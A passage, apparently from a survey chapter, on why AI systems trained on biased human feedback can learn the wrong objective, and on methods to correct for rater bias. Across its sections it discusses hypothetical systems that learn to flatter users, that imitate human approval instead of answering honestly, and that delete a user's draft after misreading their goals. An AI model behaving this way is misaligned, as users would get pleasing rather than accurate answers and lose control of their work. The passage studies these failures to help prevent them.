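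Christiano thought that simple error models were good enough for narrow tasks such as driving, where people behave almost rationally, but would probably fail for designing a city or running a company. He also doubted that describing all human imperfections would be easier than describing all human behaviour. He thought cognitive science might eventually supply an answer, but was more likely to show that the question was not well defined.

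### Many explanations for the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a formal version of this difficulty in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair of a reward function, R, and a planner, p. The planner is the procedure, including its biases, that turns what the person wants into what the person does. A pair explains the person's behaviour, π, if p(R) = π.

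Suppose a rater always chooses the flattering reply. At least four pairs explain this:

| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Sensibly, but with a weakness for flattery |
| Whatever the rater in fact chooses | Perfectly rationally |
| The opposite of whatever the rater chooses | By always picking the worst option |
| Nothing | By following a fixed habit |

Most people would find only the first pair reasonable. The other three are degenerate, because anyone could construct them from the behaviour alone without learning anything about the person. The third happens to favour the accurate reply here, but it would also reverse every comparison the rater got right.

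Armstrong and Mindermann first show that, for any reward function and any behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. Observing behaviour therefore cannot rule out any objective, even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Whatever policy an AI system follows, its regret under some possible objective is at least half the largest possible regret, much as in Turner's result about reversed objectives.

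Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the pair. They then argue in three steps:

1. Anyone who has a pair can produce the behaviour by applying the planner to the reward function. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
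2. Each degenerate pair takes only a short addition to a program for the behaviour, so all three are close to the minimum length.
3. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged. A person who pursues R and a person who perversely pursues the opposite of −R are therefore about equally simple.

These steps assume a programming language that can express such operations briefly. The conclusion that simplicity favours the wrong pair also depends on Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the reasonable pair is substantially more complex than the minimum. They point out that the reasonable pair must include many details of human bias, such as why anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an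 argument.

### How far the theorem reaches

Critics have focused on the conjecture. The reasonable pair is complex, but so is human behaviour. If people's brains work by pursuing goals through a flawed procedure, describing those goals and that procedure might be the shortest way to describe the behaviour. The degenerate pairs would be slightly longer, and Occam's razor would favour the reasonable pair.

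Critics also argue that the reasoning proves too much. A physicist could explain the history of the universe with a "law" that lists every event, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, suggests that preferences are different because two physical theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice. Two objectives that predict the same ratings are not interchangeable, because a system that pursued one might flatter its users, while a system that pursued the other might correct them.

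As the critics say, nobody has proved that simplicity selects a degenerate pair, but the reversal in the third step does not depend on the conjecture. The critics have not shown that the reasonable pair is the simplest, either. The shortest description of a brain may not divide into an objective and a planner. Somebody would then still have to decide which parts of it an AI system should respect and which it should improve on.

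Separating what people want from the errors they make requires assumptions that observation cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they concern which objectives are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They argue that people must already share some of them, because people often agree about each other's mistakes. Assuming that people usually get more of what they want than they would by trying to fail excludes the reversed pair, but not the rational rater who wants flattery. Excluding that rater requires a more specific assumption, such as that people asking factual questions want true answers.

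### Accurate predictions from the wrong objective

Testing an error model by how well it predicts behaviour can favour the wrong objective, as Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans explained in a 2017 post. In their example, someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring work is right on 99 of the 100 days. A model that has the right goal but misjudges two of the days is right on only 98, so a developer who compared the two on accuracy would choose the wrong objective.

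They also simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. One model assumed that Alice was rational apart from random noise. After she had put the task off for six days, it assigned a very high probability to the hypothesis that finishing mattered less to her than avoiding the work. When she finally did the work, the model attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returned roughly to its starting value. Another model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, an excessive preference for immediate rewards, and never assigned a high probability to the hypothesis that Alice didn't care.

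The second model did better because Steinhardt and Evans had included the right bias among its possibilities. Many other errors could still mislead the model. Someone who keeps forgetting a password may appear to like resetting it. Someone who walks to a café that has already closed may appear to want a walk, unless the model allows for the person not knowing the opening hours.

More detailed predictions may not be enough to identify the right explanation. Steinhardt and Evans thought it reasonable to expect that they would be, since a student who wants to pass an exam studies differently from one who loves studying, but they gave a counterexample from the history of language modelling. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, yet models that treated text as a simple sequence of words predicted it better. Steinhardt and Evans suggested giving extra weight to predictions that depend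 closely on the objective. In the boring work example, a useful prediction would be whether the person carries on after the goal disappears.

### What a slightly wrong error model costs

No error model will be perfect, so it matters whether a small mistake in the model causes only a small mistake in the inferred objective. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that it can cause a large one. Their learner observes a person's actions and picks the reward function that makes those actions most probable under its model of the person. For tasks with continuous actions, and for any assumed model and dataset, they construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model's predictions in every situation, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half its largest possible value.

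The construction is adversarial. Suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1 and usually prefers low numbers, but is a billion times more likely than the model expects to pick from one window near the top that is a trillionth wide. The person still picks from that window only about once in a thousand choices, so the model is nearly right about their behaviour overall. But if the dataset is a single choice from the window, the learner concludes that the person prefers high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the observed data would have to fall exactly where the person departs from the model.

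They then prove a more encouraging result:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between real and assumed behaviour

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The result requires that a single reward function fits the data best when the learner uses the correct model of the person. It also requires strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards by at least c as the numbers defining the reward change. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make them more likely to choose vanilla again. Many natural biases seem to satisfy this condition, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates it.

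The flattery example satisfies both conditions if the developer limits the reward gap to between −1 and 1. Suppose the developer's model ignores the bias completely. If the bias is 0.3, the squared error in the gap is 0.09, and the theorem guarantees at most 0.12. If the bias is 1.5, the squared error is 2.25, and the theorem guarantees at most 7.7, which is useless here because no squared error in this range can exceed 4. A linear bound is therefore useful for refining a model that is already good, but may be uninformative for one that leaves out a strong bias.

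Hong and colleagues gave simulated players biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence about their control, in mazes and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The error in the inferred reward generally grew with the error in the learner's model of the player. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. These people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then blended the imitation with a near-optimal player in varying proportions and used each blend as the learner's model. The learner inferred the landing pad's position more accurately as the imitation's share grew.

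This is evidence that real human biases need not behave like the adversarial example. But the learner had to infer only one number, the position of the pad, and its model improved because the researchers mixed in the correct answer. A developer studying human feedback must infer many more unknowns and has no correct model to mix in.

### Which mistakes in the model are harmless

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues compare reward functions by the distance between their numerical values, which can be misleading. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 makes this distance huge without changing which policy is better. A reward function with tiny values and its negative are close together, yet they rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse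 and Abate instead use a distance that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. They also object that data seldom single out one best-fitting reward function.

For the most common models of noisy rationality, they show that a wrong model is harmless exactly when the person behaves as the model would predict for someone with a slightly different objective. Biased raters behave like unbiased raters who value flattery 1.5 points more, but that objective differs more than slightly from the intended one because it reverses the order of the two replies.

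If a developer misjudges how noisy people's choices are, every inferred reward gap may be twice or half its true size, but the order of the policies stays the same. By contrast, Skalse and Abate prove that even the smallest error in the discount factor can lead a learner to an objective almost unrelated to the true one. The same is true of a small error about how the person believes actions affect the world.

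For example, a person who doesn't care about visiting a certain room may discount future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, while the learner assumes 0.98. The learner can explain the person's indifference with a reward of 980 for entering the room and −1,000 for leaving one step later, because 980 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 0. At the person's real discount factor, each visit is worth 980 − 0.99 × 1,000 = −10, so a system that optimised this reward would avoid the room. Scaling up both rewards would make the error arbitrarily large.

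Hong and colleagues also studied errors in the discount factor and found that their effect grew gradually. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about which objectives are possible. In Hong and colleagues' mazes, the only unknown was the reward for reaching the goal, so the learner could not infer huge bonuses and penalties that cancelled out. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function. They accept that a restricted set might avoid the problem, but point out that it must still contain the true objective, as robust optimisation also requires.

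The discounting result matters less when a rater compares two finished replies than when a system learns from long sequences of actions. Skalse and Abate conclude more generally that developers should examine learned rewards carefully. They suggest combining observed behaviour with other kinds of data, or optimising the policy on the assumption that the reward may be wrong. The second suggestion leads back to robust optimisation, so modelling human error may not remove the need for it.

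### Learning the bias from behaviour

If nobody can write down a good model of human error, a neural network might learn one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt. One of its examples is a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A system that assumes the wrong bias may conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

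Shah and colleagues trained a network to act as the planner, predicting what the person would do from a task and a reward function. They could then hold the planner fixed and adjust the reward function until the predictions matched the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that this cannot work without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This still allows the reversed pair, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the system knows the true reward for some of the tasks.

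The demonstrators were simulated agents moving around a grid, with biases such as overconfidence, short planning horizons and hyperbolic discounting. An agent that discounts hyperbolically might prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Learning the planner sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this hurt performance far more than learning the bias helped. Even an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of rationality did better.

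These results predate large language models, and a modern network might plan much better, but the assumptions would still be necessary. Shah and colleagues called the first assumption strong, since people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. For instance, a model of how raters misjudge medical answers might not accurately describe how they misjudge computer programs.

### Giving biased comparisons less weight

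A more recent approach asks a language model which comparisons look biased, and so does not need a complete theory of human error. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, change the part of the Bradley–Terry formula that represents how reliably people choose the better response. Developers usually treat this number, β, as a constant. Horter and colleagues calculate it separately for each comparison:

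β = σ(k × (θ − D))

Here D is the detector's estimate of the probability that the rater's choice reflects a bias. The threshold θ determines how high D must be to lower the weight, and k determines how sharply the weight falls. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, for example, a choice with a 20 per cent chance of bias gets a weight of 0.95, and one with an 80 per cent chance gets 0.05.

The detector assesses the rater's choice as well as the question. In a well-known experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most of them judged it more likely that Linda was a bank teller and an active feminist than that she was a bank teller, although the first can't be more likely than the second. A rater who avoids this mistake keeps a high weight, even though the question is tempting. A filter that removes surprising labels would discard this rater's answer.

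If three labels favour the biased response for every one that favours the right response, the correction must make each correct label count more than three times as much as each biased one for the reward model to rank the right response first. Applying the same β to every label doesn't change the ranking, because the labels keep their relative weight.

Horter and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to trigger cognitive biases. They constructed the preference labels themselves, so that the biased answer usually won, and then trained a language model on the resulting rewards. On the larger dataset, CogBias, the language model gave the right answer this often:

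| Biased labels for each correct one | Constant β | Adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The same language model scored 42.4 per cent before any of this training. With three biased labels for each correct one, ordinary training almost eliminated right answers, while the adjusted weights clearly improved on the original score. Performance on a separate test of truthfulness barely changed. On the smaller dataset, the adjusted method scored 49.2 per cent, against 9 to 10 per cent for constant weights. That test set had only 21 questions, and the improvement over the original model was not statistically significant.

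The results depended heavily on the detector's accuracy. On CogBias, a fairly small language model identified the more biased response in 82 per cent of pairs. For the 21 types of bias it detected more than 85 per cent of the time, the adjusted method beat ordinary training by more than 80 percentage points. For the four types where its accuracy was below 55 per cent, the improvement was at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues also added random noise to the detector's scores and found that the useful changes in weight remained larger on average than the harmful ones. They did not train new models with the noisier weights, so this does not show how well the method would work with a poor detector.

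The detector also relied partly on known answers. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each type of bias to find where the detector had the direction backwards, and they chose k and θ by testing on questions with known answers. Without such answers, a developer would not know how much to reduce the weights. In the flattery example, if the weight multiplies each label's penalty, the accurate reply ranks first once votes for it count about 1.9 times as much as votes for flattery. Recovering the true gap takes a ratio of about 4.5 (e^1.5), so the developer must still know the size of the bias.

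The constructed datasets always contained some correct labels to give more weight to, but if every rater in a real dataset chooses flattery, reducing the weight of those labels leaves nothing to learn from. The constructed datasets also used questions with right answers and biases that psychologists have studied for decades. A detector may be worse at recognising a preference for confident or nicely formatted replies, especially if it has the same bias.

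The detector supplies what Armstrong and Mindermann call the normative assumption, since it determines which choices count as mistakes. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but argue that the risk is acceptable where experiments have established that people reason badly. That defence is weaker for flattery, because someone who prefers a gentle reply may be making a mistake or may simply want kindness.

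### People who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with experience, which gives an observer another way to tell them apart from preferences. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a system that watches someone who is still learning what they like. The system sees the person's choices but not the rewards they experience. Someone who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers did not necessarily want the earlier ones.

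What the observer can learn depends on how the person improves. If the person is a no-regret learner, whose average loss (regret) per choice shrinks towards zero, the observer can do well by predicting that the person's latest choice is the best one. When rewards range from 0 to 1 and the person's total regret after T choices is at most f(T), the observer's total regret is at most 1 + f(T). For example, if the person's total regret is at most the square root of T, the observer's is at most 101 points over 10,000 choices, or about 0.01 per choice.

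But this observer cannot work out how much the person likes the other options. Someone who likes comedies almost as much as thrillers may end up watching only thrillers, and so may someone who hates comedies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any method of inferring the full reward function, there is a no-regret learner for whom the method's total error keeps growing in proportion to the number of choices made. These errors would matter if thrillers became unavailable and the system had to choose something else.

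Alternatively, the person may learn the true rewards but still choose with some randomness, as in the Bradley–Terry model. This randomness helps the observer. If the person eventually watches thrillers 73 per cent of the time and comedies 27 per cent, an observer who knows how random the choices are can calculate the gap between the rewards from these proportions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who matches these long-run frequencies can recover the rewards, apart from a constant, with an average error that shrinks over time. They conjecture similar guarantees for other ways of measuring the error but have not yet proved them.

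Both results require the person's systematic mistakes to fade. That is plausible for someone choosing films, who learns after each one whether they enjoyed it. A rater who approves a flattering but false reply usually does not find out about the mistake, and may still be making it after a thousand comparisons. Under these models, an observer would then treat the persistent mistake as a preference.

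## Using trusted labels or the model's own knowledge

A developer cannot use ratings alone to separate what raters want from how they err, and so needs information that does not come from the biased raters. One source is a small set of labels that specialists have checked carefully. Another is the pretrained model, which may have a usable concept of accuracy or helpfulness before anyone gives it feedback.

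### Measuring the bias on a checked sample

Suppose raters have compared thousands of flattering and accurate replies, and chose the flattering one 66 per cent of the time. The developer draws a random sample of these comparisons and asks specialists to judge them again, with access to sources and no time limit. On this sample, the raters chose flattery 36 percentage points more often than the specialists did. The developer subtracts the difference:

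corrected share = 0.66 − 0.36 = 0.30

The log-odds of 0.30 are −0.85, which is the intended reward gap from the earlier example. The developer has measured the bias without needing to know its cause. Statisticians call this kind of correction prediction-powered inference.

The specialists' labels would also give an unbiased estimate on their own, so the only use of the biased labels is to reduce random error. They may not reduce it much. Suppose the specialists judge 100 comparisons, and the raters' only mistake is sometimes to choose flattery where the specialists choose accuracy. The specialists' labels alone have a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. Subtracting the full difference makes this slightly worse, at 4.8 points. A weighted version does better:

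estimate = specialists' share + λ × (raters' share overall − raters' share on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the simple subtraction, and setting it to 0 ignores the raters. The best value here is about 0.45, which lowers the standard error to 4.0 points. This is as good as having 128 specialist labels instead of 100, and adding more biased labels, however many, would not lower the error further.

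The correction also assumes that the checked comparisons resemble the rest. Specialists can verify easy questions more cheaply, so a developer may be tempted to check only those. Suppose the bias is much larger on hard questions:

| Questions | Raters choosing flattery | Specialists choosing flattery | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 52% | 36% | 16 points |
| Hard half | 80% | 24% | 56 points |
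| All | 66% | 30% | 36 points |

A developer who checked only the easy half would subtract 16 points from 66 and conclude that the two replies were equally good. A random sample gives the right average correction, 36 points, but subtracting that everywhere would still put the share for hard questions at 44 per cent instead of 24. If a topic makes up 2 per cent of the data, a random sample of 100 comparisons will include only about two on it. So the developer needs to check extra comparisons on the topics where errors would do most harm, and estimate the bias separately for each topic.

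A sample can also go out of date as training leads the policy to write replies unlike those the specialists checked. *Trust Functions* (2026), which studies when a student model should trust a weaker teacher, notes that confidently wrong labels can completely destabilise training when the data changes in this way.

Any error the specialists make carries over into the result. If they also choose flattery 10 points too often, the measured bias falls to 26 points and the corrected share is 40 per cent.

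### Leaving in some bias to reduce random error

*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of correction to training. It combines a small set of human labels, which it treats as correct, with many labels from an AI "teacher" that may favour long or flattering answers. A developer worried about human bias would replace the AI teacher with ordinary raters and use specialists' labels as the trusted set.

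Training changes a model by following gradients, which give the direction that most quickly reduces its prediction loss. ABC-Align calculates three: V from the trusted labels, T from the teacher's labels on the same comparisons, and U from the teacher's labels on a much larger unchecked batch. It combines them as follows:

update = T + a × (V − T) + b × (U − T)

The update removes a fraction a of the teacher's bias, while b affects only random variation. The model learns only from the trusted labels when a = 1 and b = 0, and only from the teacher when a = 0 and b = 1.

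Earlier methods kept a at 1 so that no bias remained, but their random error then depended on the small trusted set. Frankel and colleagues show that, when the unchecked set is very large, the total error is smallest at:

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

Here B is the size of the teacher's bias, n is the number of trusted labels, and S is the random variation in those labels' gradients that the teacher's labels cannot account for. If B² is 0.04 and S is 1, the best a is 0.67 with 50 trusted labels and 0.95 with 500, so the method removes more of the bias when there are more trusted labels.

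In practice, the developer does not know B or S, so the algorithm adjusts a and b during training:

1. It starts with a = 1 and b = 0, which uses only the trusted labels.
2. At each step, it draws a trusted batch and an unchecked batch, calculates the three gradients and updates the model.
3. It splits the trusted batch in half and compares the halves, to estimate the effect of the teacher's bias without counting the same random errors twice.
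4. It changes a and b to reduce the estimated total error, then repeats from step 2.

Frankel and colleagues first tested ABC-Align on simulated preferences, where the true reward was a weighted sum of 20 features. The trusted set had 50 comparisons. The teacher labelled 5,000 more using weights shifted in a fixed direction, so its errors were systematic. When the shift was small, ABC-Align was nearly as accurate as training on the teacher alone, and more accurate than training on the trusted labels alone or using either of two unbiased corrections. Most of the gain came on close comparisons. As the shift grew, ABC-Align relied more on the trusted labels and its accuracy declined gradually.

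The simulated bias was mild, though. The true weights were typically more than four times as large as the biggest shift, so even the most biased teacher would have ranked only about 7 per cent of pairs wrongly. The experiment does not show how the method performs when most raters prefer the worse answer.

Most of the language model experiments used randomly flipped labels, but one used real AI teachers whose disagreements with people concentrated on features such as length and formatting. People had labelled 5 per cent of the comparisons. The resulting reward models ranked this share of held-out pairs correctly:

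| Teacher's agreement with people | Human labels only | All labels, uncorrected | Best unbiased correction tested | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

In the bottom row, the teacher was an untrained network that agreed with people no more often than chance. Surprisingly, ABC-Align still beat training on human labels alone by 5 points, which suggests that some of its advantage comes from something other than the teacher's knowledge. The table is good evidence that a small trusted set can prevent the damage from a poor teacher, but weaker evidence about how much a biased teacher adds.

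The paper also adapts the method to reinforcement learning, where both the trusted source and the teacher score fresh responses from the current policy. This addresses the problem of an outdated sample, but it requires new trusted scores throughout training. The experiment used school mathematics problems, for which a program could check the answers.

### Finding labels that fit together

A pretrained language model has learned to predict text but has not been trained on human feedback. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) argue that such a model already represents concepts such as truth and helpfulness, so a developer may only need to draw them out.

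Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the model. It scores each set on two measures:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

To calculate mutual predictability, the algorithm hides each label in turn, computes the probability the model gives it based on all the others, and adds up the logarithms. The total is −0.42 for four labels that the model predicts with 90 per cent confidence, and −2.04 for four at 60 per cent. An example of a contradiction is two different answers to the same sum that are both labelled "true". The number α sets the balance between the two measures.

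In one of the paper's examples, the model labels four claims about which behaviour is more harmless as true or false. Two claims compare lying with honesty, one in each direction, and the other two do the same for cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Four sets of labels avoid contradictions. The set that marks "honesty is more harmless" and "correct code is more harmless" as true scores highest, because the model can predict each of these labels well from the other. The set with every label reversed is also consistent, and only the model's existing concept of "harmless" makes it less likely.

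Checking every possible set would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to about eight examples and resolves any contradictions.
2. It picks another example, which may already have a label, and gives it the label the model considers most probable given the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent options for that pair and keeps whichever scores best.
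4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it may still accept, but less often after larger falls and later in the search.

Occasionally accepting a worse score helps the search escape a poor starting point. Because step 2 can return to old examples, the algorithm can also correct early mistakes. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately. After the search, the developer trains the model on the finished labels.

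### How the labels compared with human ones

Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3 models on labels from several sources and measured how often the trained models were right:

| Task | Verified labels | Ordinary human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
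| Guessing which blog author was male | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | 79.7% |

On the blog task, people were right only about 60 per cent of the time, so ICM drew out an ability that the model could not have learned from their labels. The misconceptions task is the most relevant to human bias because it consists of questions that many people get wrong in the same way. On that task, ICM scored within about a point of training on verified answers, although the gap was larger with a smaller model.

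The result for helpful replies is weak evidence that ICM avoids biases the raters share. The training labels came from one person per comparison, while the test answers came from a majority vote of four people. ICM predicted the majority vote better, which shows that it avoided some of the individual raters' errors. But if all the raters had overvalued flattery, the test would have counted a preference for flattery as correct.

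In the same paper, Wen and colleagues used a faster version of ICM to label 5,000 comparisons. They used these labels to train a reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet, then trained an assistant against it. They trained a second assistant against a reward model that had learned from Anthropic's production-grade human labels. A separate reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, gave the two assistants similar average scores. The ICM assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. They suspect that the human labels were better for tasks with clear right answers.

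The ICM reward model was less accurate on average than one trained on 5,000 human labels. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models had close to chance accuracy, while the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66 per cent. The ICM model beat a Sonnet reward model trained on 512 human labels by an average of 6 per cent.

ICM did no better than chance when the intended preference was arbitrary. Wen and colleagues built pairs of poems in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better. Similarly, a company may want its chatbot to follow an unusual refund policy, and a model that has never encountered that policy can't discover it by maximising coherence.

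*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats coherence as a preference for behaviour to which the pretrained model already assigns high probability. It proves that self-improvement succeeds when the model's prior expectations approximate the process that generates the right answers. A high coherence score cannot show that this condition holds, because a model with the wrong expectations can also find a coherent set of labels.

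### When a prominent feature is the wrong one

If the most noticeable difference between the replies in each pair is whether they agree with the user, labels that always favour agreement will be consistent and easy to predict from one another. A search for coherent labels may therefore select them even with no biased rater involved.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested for this and two related problems. They had a model label some examples, use those labels as a guide to label more, and repeat. This method takes less compute than ICM, which they did not run, and earlier work had found it similarly accurate. They also tested probes, which look for a direction in a model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones. Some probes used no labels, and others learned from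 easy labelled statements, such as claims that one number is larger than another.

In the test of prominent features, the models had to identify the correct solution in each pair of mathematics solutions. The researchers modified one solution in each pair at random, so the modification gave no clue about which was right. Accuracy fell most when a character in the prompt agreed with the modified solution, by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

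A second experiment used political statements labelled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. Specifying the concept in the prompt was not enough to prevent the labels from tracking a more prominent one.

The training examples may also be nearly all of one kind. A company trying to detect malicious computer commands, for instance, will have mostly harmless ones to learn from. Canavan and colleagues measured how often each method ranked a malicious sequence of commands as more suspicious than a harmless one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. When at least 99 per cent of the training examples were harmless, no method that learned from them exceeded 75 per cent. A probe trained on easy labelled statements reached 87 per cent with a 70-billion-parameter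 model, but only 67 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter one.

Some questions have no answer the model could know, and these remain a challenge. The researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as claims about what a government should do. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the opinions. Several methods ranked the mathematics solutions well, but all of them spread their scores for the opinions almost as widely as those for the mathematics. A developer could not use these scores to tell which answers to trust.

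The paper also tests two possible improvements. The first combines unlabelled hard examples, which show which concepts are prominent, with labelled easy ones, which help exclude the wrong concepts. The second combines many different probes, in case the most prominent concept is wrong but a less prominent one is right. Both sometimes helped. For example, combining probes based on the main patterns in the model's activity avoided the confusion between accuracy and political leaning. But neither method worked reliably across the tests.

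Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the datasets were unrealistic and that they did not test methods that fine-tune the whole model. They could measure the failures only because they had the right answers. A developer who used the same methods for lack of those answers might not notice anything wrong until the system failed in use.

### Tasks that nobody can check

Specialists cannot supply trusted labels for some tasks because they are likely to be wrong too. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* distinguishes these tasks from ones that are merely hard to define. Nobody can write an exact rule for recognising a bus in a photograph, but people judge such photographs well. They are much less reliable at judging whether a set of experiments shows that a new AI system is safe.

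Science has often corrected mistakes of this kind through later experiments. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. The paper argues that AI safety may not allow for later correction, because a developer who wrongly judges a dangerous system to be safe may release it before anyone discovers the mistake.

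As with ensembles of reward models, extra evidence helps less when the pieces share an error. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten would be wrong whenever a shared assumption is false, and that assumption has a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance is at least 5 per cent. AI systems doing research may share more assumptions than human researchers do, because copies of the same model have the same training.

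Shared errors limit the benefit of combining sources of information about the intended objective. Specialists, ordinary raters and a pretrained model may all rate a reply as good because of the same misconception. The model learned from human writing, so its ratings are not fully independent evidence.

### What easy cases would have to show

One response is to train a system on easy cases with verified answers and hope it behaves as well on hard ones. But an honest system and one that predicts human approval would give the same answers on most easy cases, as the direct translator and the human simulator do in the diamond example.

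Suppose a developer has 1,000 verified cases, and ordinary raters would judge 980 of them correctly. A system that perfectly copied the raters would score 98 per cent. An honest system that made occasional mistakes might score 97 per cent, so choosing by total score would favour the wrong system. The 20 cases that raters get wrong are much more informative, because a system that copies the raters would fail all 20. The developer should therefore report results on those cases separately and collect more like them.

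The developer would also need to show that success carries over to harder cases whose answers are known but were not used in training. These should include cases where a prominent feature, such as agreement with the user, points to the wrong answer. The success would also have to continue in deployment, when users ask new kinds of question.

Recent evidence on generalisation across difficulty is mixed. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked the questions in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had answered them. Neither training on easy questions nor training on hard ones consistently improved performance across the whole range of difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that, on tasks such as planning a series of steps, training on simpler problems improved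 performance on more complex ones with every method except ordinary imitation of worked examples. Accuracy still fell as complexity rose.

Both studies used tasks with known answers and defined hard questions as those that were complex or that models often got wrong. The hard questions for human feedback are those on which people approve wrong answers, and they may be quite different. For example, a question about a common misconception can be easy for a model but hard for a rater. Canavan and colleagues' probe results are more relevant to this problem, because the probe was trained on simple statements and then tested on something unrelated. Its success at detecting malicious commands with the larger model is promising, but probes trained in the same way also confused accuracy with political leaning.

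*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests two ways to build better tests. Researchers could train a system with non-expert feedback on tasks that only experts can judge, then have experts mark the results. They could also use research projects that finished after the model's training cutoff, so that people know the outcomes but the training data doesn't include them. Both tests would measure whether good behaviour extends beyond what the people giving feedback can check. Applying the results to questions that no expert can answer would still require either a theory that reliably predicts how training generalises or a better way to judge the answers.
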